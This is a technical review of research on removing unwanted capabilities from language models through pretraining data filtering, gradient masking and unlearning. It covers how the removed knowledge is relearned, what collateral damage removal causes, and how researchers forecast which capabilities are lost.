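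In an Anthropic study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect. They removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code or prose. But the unfiltered model was only a little better than guessing, so there was not much knowledge to remove.

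An overly aggressive filter hurt the model mainly in chemistry and biology. More surprisingly, the classifier that scored best on artificial test documents didn't make the best filter. Adding it as a second check slightly raised the model's score on the weapons questions. The artificial documents may have been too unlike the real training text.

Large developers have published few details about leaving capabilities out of training. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the pretraining data for an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies avoid revealing how they pretrain their models because of competition and copyright.

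### How much training brings the knowledge back

Filtered models can still learn the missing subject later, but the amount of text this takes varies widely between studies. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers over 10,000 steps and report substantial resistance to relearning throughout. Maiwald and colleagues describe those 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data, as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, about 100,000 tokens of medical research articles undid document filtering, and 230,000 undid token filtering.

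Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, got a very different figure from a much smaller model. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia without its biology articles. The model then needed 85 million tokens of biology to match the biology loss of an unfiltered model, which is well over half of the about 137 million tokens that filtering had removed.

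The choice of test probably explains much of this difference. Glarou and Jaggi's models had learned from web pages, so a little training on research articles could lower the loss just by teaching the style. The Wikipedia model had already learned the style of encyclopedia articles and lacked only the biology. A developer forecasting how soon a capability will return has to specify the test used to detect it.

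Model size also affects recovery, though not always in the same direction. Rathi and Radford's larger models needed less further training to recover than their smaller ones, measured as a share of pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models, which all trained on the same amount of data. Their largest model still recovered its loss on viral proteins with less than half a percent of its pretraining compute.

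These experiments all used text from the forget domain, but the return forecast is about training on something else. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous-biology scores unchanged, while training on deliberately false biology documents, some of them full of references to high-school cell biology, often raised the scores. The false documents can't have taught the right answers directly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that they made the models more attuned to biology in general and so better at exploiting patterns in the questions. If so, training on a neighboring subject can raise a score without restoring the missing knowledge.

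A developer can reduce a capability below the level that transfer from other text supplies. Glarou and Jaggi added a step of gradient ascent on the removed medical documents after every 50 steps of normal training. In their largest model, this raised the loss on medical answers by 4.09, compared with 1.27 for document filtering alone. The loss on biology rose by 0.59 instead of 0.44. Recovering the medical ability took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering. Gradient ascent therefore removed some of the medical ability that came from other text, with little additional harm to biology.

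### Gradient masking

Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Gradient masking, which keeps all the data in training, is meant to tolerate such errors.

Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of each layer for the forget domain. In their first experiment, they reserved 64 of each layer's 2,048 neurons and one of its 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. They divide the training text into three groups and treat each differently.

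| Text | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as retain domain | All except reserved | All except reserved |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for forget-domain text stops the model from storing that knowledge in the ordinary weights. The rule for retain-domain text trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes the knowledge stored there. An earlier method, *gradient routing*, blocks gradients as they pass back through the network, which disturbs learning in other weights and still lets some forget-domain knowledge into them. Shilov and colleagues instead compute the full gradient and then cancel the unwanted updates.

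Masking differs most from filtering in how it handles unlabelled examples. Once labelled examples have made the reserved weights good at the forget domain, unlabelled examples from that domain mostly change those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the reserved weights were removed, the model did as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage into the ordinary weights was less than 1% of the unlabelled text. With filtering, all of the unlabelled text would have trained the ordinary weights. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

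An experiment on Wikipedia compared masking with two data filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. On the neighboring subjects, the masked model's loss was between those of the two filtered models. Masking needed 5% to 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

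Although the weak filter removed only biology, it raised the loss on medicine, chemistry and environmental science above that of the unfiltered model. The filtered model did slightly better on more distant subjects, such as history and geography, because the freed training time went to them. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens after masking, as many as after the strict filter.

Roland and colleagues add a separate removable module for each subject. When they labelled only half of the training text, their model performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. With complete labels, the two methods gave similar results, but theirs needs only one training run to produce a model with any chosen combination of subjects. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the same idea to mixture-of-experts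 models, which send each token to a few of many specialized parts, called experts. It trains only the experts and the routers that choose between them and freezes the layers that all tokens share, so any knowledge of the removed domain already in those layers presumably remains.

Masking solves a labeling problem but doesn't remove entanglement. Shilov and colleagues don't expect it to beat a perfect filter, because the ordinary weights can still learn about the forget domain from the rest of the training data. Roland and colleagues say all such methods are limited because a clean separation may be impossible if the unwanted capability overlaps heavily with wanted ones.

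### Skills with no text of their own

A classifier can recognize texts about medicine or virology and texts in Spanish, but reasoning isn't confined to a recognizable set of texts. Legal arguments, repair manuals and detective stories all contain some, and a developer who removed every example would have little left to train on. Planning and persuasion are similar. For skills like these, nearly all of the training signal comes from text about something else, so transfer from the remaining data should be large and filtering should achieve little. As a small example, Marosi and Antal's chess model learned to answer checks almost as well as a fully trained one without training on any replies to check.

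O'Brien and colleagues saw this limit in their own models. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read and apply them, so they did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which need no special knowledge. In earlier work by others, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful behavior.

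Many capabilities that worry developers combine specific knowledge with general skill. Breaking into a computer system takes facts about particular software, which a filter could remove, and general skill in reading code and planning, which it could not. The results for medicine are evidence only about removing specific knowledge. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text *about* medicine, whereas the ideal filter would find text that *improves* medical ability, whatever its subject. They suggest scoring training examples by their measured influence on the unwanted capability. For a general skill, however, the highest-scoring examples would probably include much of the text that the wanted capabilities depend on.

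## What unlearning damages besides its target

Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned both the forget domain and related capabilities. Its losses during unlearning therefore test the forecast of collateral damage more directly than filtering can, because a model trained on filtered data never had the capabilities.

### Reading the damage off a curve

Most unlearning methods have an adjustable strength, such as step size. Increasing it removes more of the forget domain and usually harms more of the model's other capabilities. A single before-and-after comparison can therefore mislead, since a method may appear to cause little damage only because it removed little of the forget domain.

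To compare models at the same level of forgetting, researchers run the unlearning method at several settings and record the rise in forget loss and retain loss as unlearning proceeds. They discard a point if another has both a larger rise in forget loss and a smaller rise in retain loss. The remaining points form a curve of retain loss against forget loss, and the height of the curve at a fixed level of forgetting is the retain cost. Suppose unlearning raises the forget loss by 0.6 and the retain loss by 0.09 in one model, but by 0.3 and 0.03 in another. The first model's retain loss rises three times as much, but its forget loss also rises twice as much. If the first model's curve also passes through 0.3 and 0.02, that model suffers less damage than the second at equal forgetting.

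*PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes auditing damage before unlearning. An average over all retained text can hide a large loss near the forget set, so the paper separates three layers: the forget set, unseen passages close to it in meaning (the adjacent domain), and passages from other domains.

The measured damage also depends on the baseline. Dolgova and Stich compare against a retrained model. This comparison leaves out losses that even perfect removal would cause. A developer deciding whether to limit a capability at all should count those losses, and so needs to compare against the model before unlearning, as Wybitul and colleagues do.

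### Two ways to unlearn

Plain gradient ascent has no natural end, because the loss on the forget text can rise without limit while the weights drift far enough to ruin the model. Adding a *retain term* counters this. At each step, the developer takes one batch of forget text and one of retain text and lowers

L = (loss on retain text) − λ × (loss on forget text),

where λ sets the strength of forgetting. The version that Wybitul and colleagues used also multiplies the forget loss on each token by p^α, where p is the probability the model currently gives to that token. With α = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 0.50. The updates therefore fall more heavily on predictions that the model still gets right.

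*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes the model's internal activity instead of targeting its predictions. At one chosen layer, it lowers

L = |h(forget) − c·u|² + β |h(retain) − h₀(retain)|².

Here h is the layer's activity in the model being changed, h₀ is the same layer's activity in the original model, u is a random direction, and c and β are constants. The first term pushes the activity on forget text toward a meaningless pattern, and the second keeps the activity on retain text close to the original. In the 16-layer models of Wybitul and colleagues, the loss was applied at layer 7, and training changed only the weights in layers 5 to 7. The later layers did not change, but on biology text they received input they could not use.

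If a retained passage produces nearly the same activity as a forget passage, the two terms of this loss pull that activity in different directions, so some collateral damage is hard to avoid. This suggests measuring, before unlearning begins, how similar the activity from retained and forget passages is.

### The entanglement score

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, made the first systematic study of why some data is harder to unlearn. They worked with image classifiers. For each training image they recorded the embedding φ, which is the network's activity just before its final classification layer. Their *entanglement score* is

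ES = [average of (φ − μ_R)² over retained images + average of (φ − μ_F)² over forget images] / ½[(μ_R − μ)² + (μ_F − μ)²],

where μ_R, μ_F and μ are the average embeddings of the retained images, the forget images and all images. The top measures how widely each group spreads around its own center. The bottom measures how far apart the centers are. Suppose the embedding is a single number, the groups are equally large and each has a variance of 1. If their centers are 4 apart, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. If their centers are 1 apart, the score is 2/0.25 = 8.

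To vary the score, they sorted the training images by distance from the overall average and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the three sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Zhao and colleagues then judged each unlearning method by how closely its result matched a retrained network:

quality = (1 − d_F)(1 − d_R)(1 − d_T),

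where each d is the difference in accuracy from the retrained network, on forget images, retained images and new images. Differences of 5, 2 and 3 points give 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.90.

Every method did worse on the highly entangled set than on the least entangled one. Methods that train the network on wrong labels did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training the network to misclassify a forget image also pushes retained images with similar embeddings toward the wrong class.

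The score has no fixed threshold at which unlearning becomes hard. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, even the least entangled set scored 964, close to the middle value on CIFAR-10. The forget sets also differed in more than entanglement, since images near the overall average are probably more typical. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that most methods had more trouble unlearning memorized images, which a network gets right only if it trained on them. Typicality could therefore affect the results independently of entanglement.

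### Damage close to the forget set in language models

The same closeness can help locate damage within a retain set. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) made language models forget facts about real-world subjects, such as the title of a writer's first novel. The closer a retained fact lay to the forget set in the model's internal representations, the more the model's answer changed after unlearning. Dolgova and Stich found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where unlearning the digit 9 did the most harm to the digits that the network represented most similarly to it.

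Xu and colleagues also used the measurement to reduce the damage. They ranked the retained facts by distance before unlearning and then trained on the nearest ones more often. The ranking hardly changed during unlearning (rank correlation 0.998), so they didn't need to recompute it. On Llama 3 8B, scores on questions about neighboring facts rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting of the target facts stayed almost the same. The original model had scored 87.6, so the extra training recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

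Knowing how facts are linked may not be enough to predict which ones unlearning will damage. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) used unlearning to remove facts drawn from databases that link people, places and things. They limited the retained facts to those more than three links from the target, so that a model could not infer one from the other. Damage still appeared to vary among the retained facts. After unlearning, the quarter whose representations most resembled those of the forget targets had an average answer probability of 0.75, against 0.85 for the quarter that resembled them least. Dahal and colleagues do not report separate figures for these quarters before unlearning, so some of the gap may have existed already.

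### Aligned gradients

Gradients show directly how the weights will change, which distances between representations do not. In the theory of a single step, the more closely the forget and retain gradients align, the less room there is to forget without harm. In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) measured this alignment in networks at an early stopping point and in the same networks after *grokking*, a delayed jump in performance on new examples that comes long after a network has fitted its training data.

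The cosine between the forget and retain gradients fell from 0.990 before the jump to 0.521 after it in a simple image network, and from 0.999 to 0.426 in a deeper one. A measure of similarity between the two sets' representations also fell, from 0.459 to 0.129. Liang and Li then removed some of the images in two of the ten classes. The table shows the deeper network's accuracy before and after gradient ascent on 15% of the images in those classes.

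| Network | Forget images | Retained training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 86.3 → 75.6 | 79.3 → 75.2 | 73.7 → 69.7 |
| Trained past the jump | 100 → 70.9 | 100 → 81.0 | 80.7 → 80.4 |

The network trained past the jump forgot more and lost almost nothing on new images, but it lost 19 points on retained training images, while the early network lost 4. Liang and Li emphasize final accuracy, which is higher for the later network in every column. If the networks are compared by the size of the drop instead, which one does better depends on which images count as retained. Unlearning may have disturbed answers the later network had memorized but spared its general skill. With another method, which adds noise to the weights that matter most for the forget images, the later network lost less than a point on retained training images.

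The evidence for language models is weaker. Liang and Li trained Phi-1.5, a small language model, on facts about invented authors, but it never went through a sudden jump, so they compared facts it had learned by the twentieth pass through the data with facts it learned later. After gradient ascent on 50 early-learned facts, a measure of how easily the facts could be extracted fell from 0.597 to 0.344, compared with 0.518 for late-learned ones. Retained facts were also damaged less. But facts that a model learns early may simply be easier, which would not be an effect of delayed generalization.

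### A controlled test of entanglement

In these studies, either the forget data or the length of training differed between the easy and hard cases, so something other than entanglement could explain the damage. Wybitul and colleagues avoided this problem by training six Wikipedia models that differed only in the share of gradient masking. Each had 254 million parameters and trained on about 3.7 billion tokens. Biology articles made up about 3.7% of that text. The adjacent domain was medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

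The researchers trained one model normally throughout and the others with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. They never deleted the weights reserved for biology, and they gave the unlearning methods no information about how each model was trained.

The researchers then checked that masking had worked as intended. They averaged each model's final-layer activity over each of 1,024 passages per domain and compared the resulting groups of points. A version of the entanglement score and two other measures all showed biology moving away from the other text as the masking percentage rose. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, which split the models into a more entangled group and a less entangled one.

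As a control, Wybitul and colleagues compared the retain and adjacent domains, which masking had treated alike. These also drifted apart, but only a third to a quarter as much. They suspect that medical and chemical articles contain unlabelled biology, which masking also moved.

They then ran each unlearning method with four to six settings and five random seeds per setting, and measured the damage to other capabilities at the point where biology loss had risen by 0.4. The table compares the ordinarily trained model with the least entangled ones.

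| Unlearning method | Reduction in retain cost | Effect on adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | About 4 times | Cost also about 4 times lower |
| Pushing weights away from their starting values | About 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | Same ordering, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear ordering |

The methods trained only on biology and retain text, so nothing protected the adjacent subjects, which were damaged more than distant ones. RMU did so little damage overall that differences between models may have been too small to detect. RMU also produced one exception on the retain text, where the model with 20% masking did about as well as the least entangled group.

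This is the best evidence so far that entanglement inside a model helps cause collateral damage. Wybitul and colleagues note that their change to the training procedure may have altered other properties too. For example, masking concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of weights, which might make it easier to remove whether or not its representations are separate. The researchers also trained only one model at each level of masking, although the consistent pattern across methods makes chance an unlikely explanation.

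All six models were trained on the same articles, so a forecast based only on the subjects, or on transfer measured in some other model, would have been the same for all of them. Measuring transfer between biology and neighboring subjects in each model would show whether transfer varies with the damage, but Wybitul and colleagues did not do this.

### Interference between tasks in one network

Domains such as biology differ in their text, but different capabilities can also use the same input. Huang, Chen and colleagues studied networks that perform several tasks on the same pictures in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (2026). They removed one task's training labels for 10% of the pictures and kept the other tasks' labels. In early tests, methods designed for a single task lowered performance on retained data by up to 25%.

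They first worked out what perfect removal would do. Let ρ be the amount of forget data divided by the amount of retain data, g_f the gradient of the forget loss, g_q the gradient of the loss on one retained example, and H the curvature of the whole retain loss. If ρ is small and the original network is at a minimum of its training loss, retraining without the forget data changes the loss on that example by about

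ρ (g_q · H⁻¹ g_f),

with everything measured at the retrained network. This is a dot product of gradients, as in the theory of a single step, but H⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the retain loss curves steeply. The average of g_q over the retain set is zero, because retraining ends at a minimum of the retain loss. To first order, then, perfect removal helps some retained examples as much as it harms others. A large average loss must come from the unlearning method or from higher-order effects.

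Huang and colleagues also use the curvature of the retain loss, H, to find a less harmful step than plain gradient ascent. Starting from the retrained network, the least damaging way to raise the forget loss by a given amount is to move along H⁻¹ g_f, where g_f is the forget gradient. Suppose a network has two weights, with a retain-loss curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the forget gradient is (1, 1). To raise the forget loss by 0.1, plain ascent moves both weights by 0.05, which raises the retain loss by ½ × (100 + 1) × 0.05² = 0.126. The best step moves the weights by about 0.001 and 0.099 and raises the retain loss by only 0.005. Some of the collateral damage in experiments may therefore come from moving the weights in a poor direction.

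One of their networks labels objects and estimates depth and surface normals in indoor photographs. The table shows its scores on new photographs after gradient ascent with a retain term.

| Labels removed | Object labelling | Depth | Normals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 71.3 | 60.5 |
| Object labelling | 66.4 | 70.0 | 50.1 |
| Depth | 74.8 | 69.7 | 50.9 |
| Normals | 74.1 | 69.7 | 46.3 |

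In the Taskonomy project, features learned for surface normals helped with depth more than depth features helped with normals. A forecast based on this transfer would be that removing normals harms depth more than the reverse. The unlearning results showed the opposite, with removal of depth labels lowering normals by 9.5 points and removal of normals labels lowering depth by 1.6. Five of the six existing methods that Huang and colleagues tested also harmed normals more than depth.

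This is only weak evidence against the forecast. The two scores use different scales, and the networks in the two projects differ. Performance on normals also fell by about 10 points whichever other task lost its labels, so the task may be fragile, like capabilities that fail first under any damage. Removing a task's labels for a tenth of the pictures is also very different from removing the whole task. Huang and colleagues mention having a network forget one task on every picture, but they do not test it.

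The same experiment suggests that gradient alignment explains only part of the harm. *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that removes from the forget gradient every component along the gradient of any retained example in the current batch. To first order, the forgetting step then leaves the loss on those examples unchanged. Yet when Huang and colleagues used the method to remove depth labels, the score for surface normals still fell to 51.1, almost as low as under gradient ascent. Curvature or pictures outside the batch could be responsible, since the method accounts for neither.

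### Removing one language task at a time

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, came closer to a capability limit by removing 24 tasks, one at a time, from the language model Llama 3.2 1B. For each task, they trained a small addition to the weights that narrows the gap between the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, with a penalty that limits the addition's effect on general text. They measured side effects by accuracy on questions from all 24 tasks and by *perplexity* on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so higher values mean worse predictions. The table shows six of the removals.

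| Task removed | Accuracy on that task | Perplexity (11.1 before) | Accuracy on all tasks (49.7 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100 → 0 | 11.1 | 51.6 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4 → 19.4 | 11.2 | 48.0 |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9 → 51.5 | 11.3 | 46.0 |
| Common sense | 94.9 → 56.4 | 12.4 | 37.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1 → 24.1 | 17.2 | 42.6 |
| Language generation | 100 → 77.8 | 50.6 | 41.5 |

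Language generation was the hardest task to isolate. Removing about a fifth of the model's ability at it raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.41 to 3.92. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the broad mechanisms that text generation shares with other tasks. Unlearning common sense caused the largest drop in the average score across all 24 tasks, nearly 12 points. Completely losing one task could lower that average by only about 4 points, so performance on other tasks must have fallen too.

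Removing mathematics seems to do little damage to other capabilities, which is surprising given how much math training helps science and logic in transfer experiments. But the target was narrow, since the questions had single-token answers and the model chose between one right answer and one wrong one. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 0% suggests that the edit reversed the model's preference, which could leave the underlying knowledge intact. Each removal was also tested on only about 20 to 40 questions.

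The removals also reached different levels of forgetting, so the table doesn't show the collateral damage at a fixed level. This strengthens the contrast for language generation, whose removal did the most damage to general text with only modest forgetting. The ranking of most other tasks by damage could change if the edits were equally strong. Fu and colleagues report an average over all tasks, so their results don't show which task suffered when another was removed, and testing the forecast of collateral damage requires those pairs.

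### When forgetting spreads to the wrong task

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) measured pairs of tasks in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B and 21 tasks with two answer choices each. For each task, they first fine-tuned the model on correct answers, then trained it on up to 1,000 examples with randomly chosen answers. If training on random answers removed the skill, accuracy on new questions would fall to 50%.

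Training a model on random answers often did not make it forget how to answer new questions. On tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model began to guess on new questions too. On common-sense and science questions, it learned the random answers to the training examples but still answered new ones correctly. Training on a tenth as many examples, or on consistently wrong answers, led to similar levels of forgetting. Two older models showed the same broad pattern.

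The researchers then tested each model on the other tasks. A model trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions well, but began to guess whether one sentence follows from another. Performance on many tasks fell more after training on random answers to a different task than after training on random answers to the same task. How much a skill declined depended mainly on the skill tested, and much less on the one the researchers had tried to remove.

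If other unlearning methods behave this way, a forecast for each pair of tasks may add little to a simple list of fragile tasks. The surface normals in Huang and colleagues' experiments fit the same pattern. A developer should therefore compare the predicted drop in a task's performance with its average drop when other capabilities are removed. Unlearning with random answers is crude, though, and may mostly disrupt how the model responds, since simple classifiers could still read the correct answers from its internal activity afterward.

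Zhang and colleagues found that a task's difficulty did not predict whether the model could forget it. Forgetting spread somewhat better to new questions when the model had been less confident in the correct answers and when its internal activity varied less from question to question. Neither property predicted which individual questions the model would forget.

They also found that the examples a model learned first tended to be the last it forgot, which seems to conflict with Liang and Li's finding that early-learned facts were easier to unlearn. The two studies used different forgetting methods and defined early learning differently. For now, the order in which a model learns things doesn't reliably predict how cleanly it can forget them.

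### Which predictors exist before removal

A forecast has to use something the developer can measure before unlearning. Most of the properties linked to damage pass that test.

| Property | Source | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| Entanglement score | Zhao and colleagues | Before |
| Separation of domains in the final layer | Wybitul and colleagues | Before |
| Distance from the forget set | Xu and colleagues | Before |
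| Similarity to the forget set | Dahal and colleagues | Not stated |
| Cosine between forget and retain gradients | Liang and Li | Before |
| Confidence and variation in activity | Zhang and colleagues | Before |
| Gradient product weighted by curvature | Huang and colleagues | Derived for the retrained network |
| Correlation between the edits that remove two tasks | Fu and colleagues | After |

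In these studies, no one trained a model on the forget domain, recorded the change in each retained capability, and compared those changes with the damage from unlearning. The gradient cosine is the closest to a transfer measurement, but it covers only a single small step and is the same in both directions.

Before the forgetting phase, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task, using the correct answers. They report how this training affected each copy only on the task it was trained on. Testing each copy on the other 20 tasks would have produced a transfer matrix to compare with their table of forgetting, covering the same model, tasks and questions.

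## Forecasting which capabilities are lost

Many of the links between similarity and damage in unlearning studies come from cases the researchers had already measured, but a forecast has to predict the damage in new cases. Researchers have made such forecasts for forgetting caused by fine-tuning, for damage caused by compression, and recently for unlearning.

### Forgetting caused by a new task

Fine-tuning a language model on a new task usually makes it worse at predicting some of its pretraining text. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, recorded this forgetting for OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining data is public. They fine-tuned 85 copies, each on a different task, and measured how much each copy's loss had risen on the same 141,876 pretraining passages. The results form a matrix of about 12 million entries, similar to a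 transfer matrix except that the targets are passages and a positive entry means harm.

The matrix has a much simpler structure than its size suggests. Suppose each task has a single strength, each passage has a single fragility, and forgetting is the product of the two. Tasks with strengths of 1 and 3 and passages with fragilities of 0.1 and 0.2 would give this matrix:

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 |
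|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Task 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A matrix like this has *rank* 1. Adding a second set of products gives rank 2, and so on, so a matrix of rank r has the form

forgetting of passage j after task i = Σₖ αᵢₖ βⱼₖ, with k running from 1 to r.

For the OLMo models, a rank-1 matrix explained more than half of the variance in forgetting, and a rank-3 matrix explained at least 69%. At rank 1, the model forgets the same passages most, whatever it learns. The additional terms capture links between particular tasks and passages. For example, OLMo-7B forgot programming discussions from Stack Overflow less when it learned to summarize and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks. These links matter more in newer models. On a smaller set of tasks, rank 3 explained over 88% of the variance for the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% for OLMo2.

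To predict the effect of a new task, Jin and Ren measured forgetting on 30 random passages and used the matrix to estimate it for the rest, much as a film site predicts a viewer's ratings from the few they have given. Their simplest method adds an average effect for the task to an average effect for the passage, so it ignores links between particular tasks and passages. Matrix factorization, which fits the low-rank form above, can use those links. The table shows prediction errors for new tasks from the same collection as the training tasks and from other collections. Jin and Ren don't state the unit, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

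| Method | OLMo-7B, same collection | OLMo-7B, other collections | MPT-7B, same collection | MPT-7B, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 7.40 | 5.83 | 13.33 | 10.02 |
| Most similar known tasks | 7.33 | 5.83 | 12.80 | 7.71 |
| Matrix factorization | 7.14 | 5.76 | 10.41 | 7.03 |
| Learned text similarity | 7.44 | 6.16 | 13.86 | 10.59 |

For OLMo-7B, matrix factorization reduced the additive method's error by only 1% to 4%. Most of what these methods could predict came from how generally harmful a task was and how generally fragile a passage was. For MPT-7B, the reduction was 22% to 30%, so links between particular tasks and passages can matter too.

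Direct measures of similarity predicted forgetting very poorly. On OLMo-1B, shared vocabulary, similar internal activity and the dot product of gradients all had correlations with forgetting of at most 0.1 in absolute value. The gradient result is the most surprising, because the dot product predicts the effect of a single small step. But fine-tuning took 1,000 steps, and individual passages are probably much noisier targets than whole domains.

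The forecast depends partly on measurements made after training, because the fine-tuned model has to be tested on the 30 passages. A version that needs less compute tests the model after a tenth of the training steps. In three settings, this version was used to choose passages for the model to revisit during the rest of training, and these reduced forgetting more than random passages did.

### Why forgetting might be simple

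Jin and Ren have no theory of why their matrices are close to low rank. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, offer a possible reason, based on simpler networks. If a network's outputs depend linearly on its weights, training on a new task B changes its outputs on an old task A by

Δf_A = −K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B.

Here r_B is the network's error on B before training. K_AB contains the dot products between the gradients of the outputs on A's examples and those on B's examples, K_BB contains the same for pairs of B's examples, and λ is a penalty on moving the weights. A developer could calculate all of this before training on B.

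In small image networks, between one and six directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the change in the old outputs. If training on different new tasks changes the old outputs along the same few directions, the forgetting matrix has, to first order, a rank of at most the number of those directions. The formula is exact only when training changes just a final linear layer. For full fine-tuning, it is an approximation that holds near the starting weights.

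A linear model that accurately predicts the effects of small weight changes can still fail to forecast forgetting. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, studied facts that language models should keep while learning new ones. They changed the weights slightly and measured how each fact's *margin* changed, which is the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer. A linear model built from these measurements predicted the effects of new small changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. Yet five preregistered forecasts of forgetting all failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any at which they had checked the linear model.

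The same measurements worked better for identifying safe facts. Su and Zhang derived an upper limit on the chance that a fact's margin would fall to almost zero during training. Their full version excludes any fact whose response to nudges could change by more than its distance from being forgotten. It certified as safe 24% of the facts that had survived a trial run, and the models forgot none of these in 34,256 further checks. A version without the exclusion certified 81% but failed in 14 of 112 experimental conditions. For a capability limit, small-step measurements may therefore be better for showing that some capabilities are safe than for predicting which ones will fail.

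### A shared order of failure

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, found that whole capabilities, like passages, differ in how fragile they are. They damaged eight language models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting some weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were methods for shrinking models. Wanda and SparseGPT delete weights that seem unimportant, and GPTQ stores the weights with less precision.

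The researchers tested 16 tasks, such as adding numbers, naming capital cities and answering science questions. Each task came in four formats, in which the model had to choose an answer, write it, put it in a data template or write it twice. The researchers preregistered their main predictions. They measured the share of ability left after damage as

c = (accuracy after damage − chance) / (original accuracy − chance),

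and modeled it as

c ≈ exp(−n × h),

where n is the fragility of a task in one format and h is the strength of the damage. At h = 0.5, a task with a fragility of 0.5 keeps 78% of its ability, and one with a fragility of 2 keeps 37%. If this model is right, the kind of damage affects how fast abilities decline but not the order in which they fail.

The order was largely the same. The table shows how closely the fragility of the tasks agreed after the researchers separated out the effect of format.

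| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of random damage, same model | 0.90 |
| Same random damage, different models | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Compression and random damage, same model | 0.875 |
| Wanda, different models | 0.924 |
| SparseGPT, different models | 0.927 |
| GPTQ, different models | 0.095 |

A developer can partly predict this order from the undamaged model. Tasks on which the model preferred the correct answer by a smaller margin failed earlier, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variation between tasks. Original accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of seven models. Within a task, the model lost facts with rare answers first. Under random damage, writing an answer was 1.5 times as fragile as choosing one, and writing it twice was 8 times as fragile.

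Wang and Bagci then forecast the accuracy of compressed models. They took each task's fragility from the random damage, used four tasks to estimate how strongly compression had damaged the model, and predicted accuracy on the other twelve. The table gives the median error for each source of fragility, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

| Source of fragility | Median error |
|---|---|
| Same model under random damage | 0.110 to 0.118 |
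| Other model families under random damage | 0.117 to 0.125 |
| Margins in the undamaged model, with format effects from other models | 0.133 to 0.142 |
| Original accuracy | 0.185 to 0.205 |
| None (every ability declines equally) | 0.200 to 0.213 |

Two runs of the same random damage with different seeds differed by a median of 0.117, so the forecast may have little room to improve. Fragility measured in other model families predicted losses almost as well as fragility measured in the model itself, so a small developer could use a published fragility profile instead of measuring its own.

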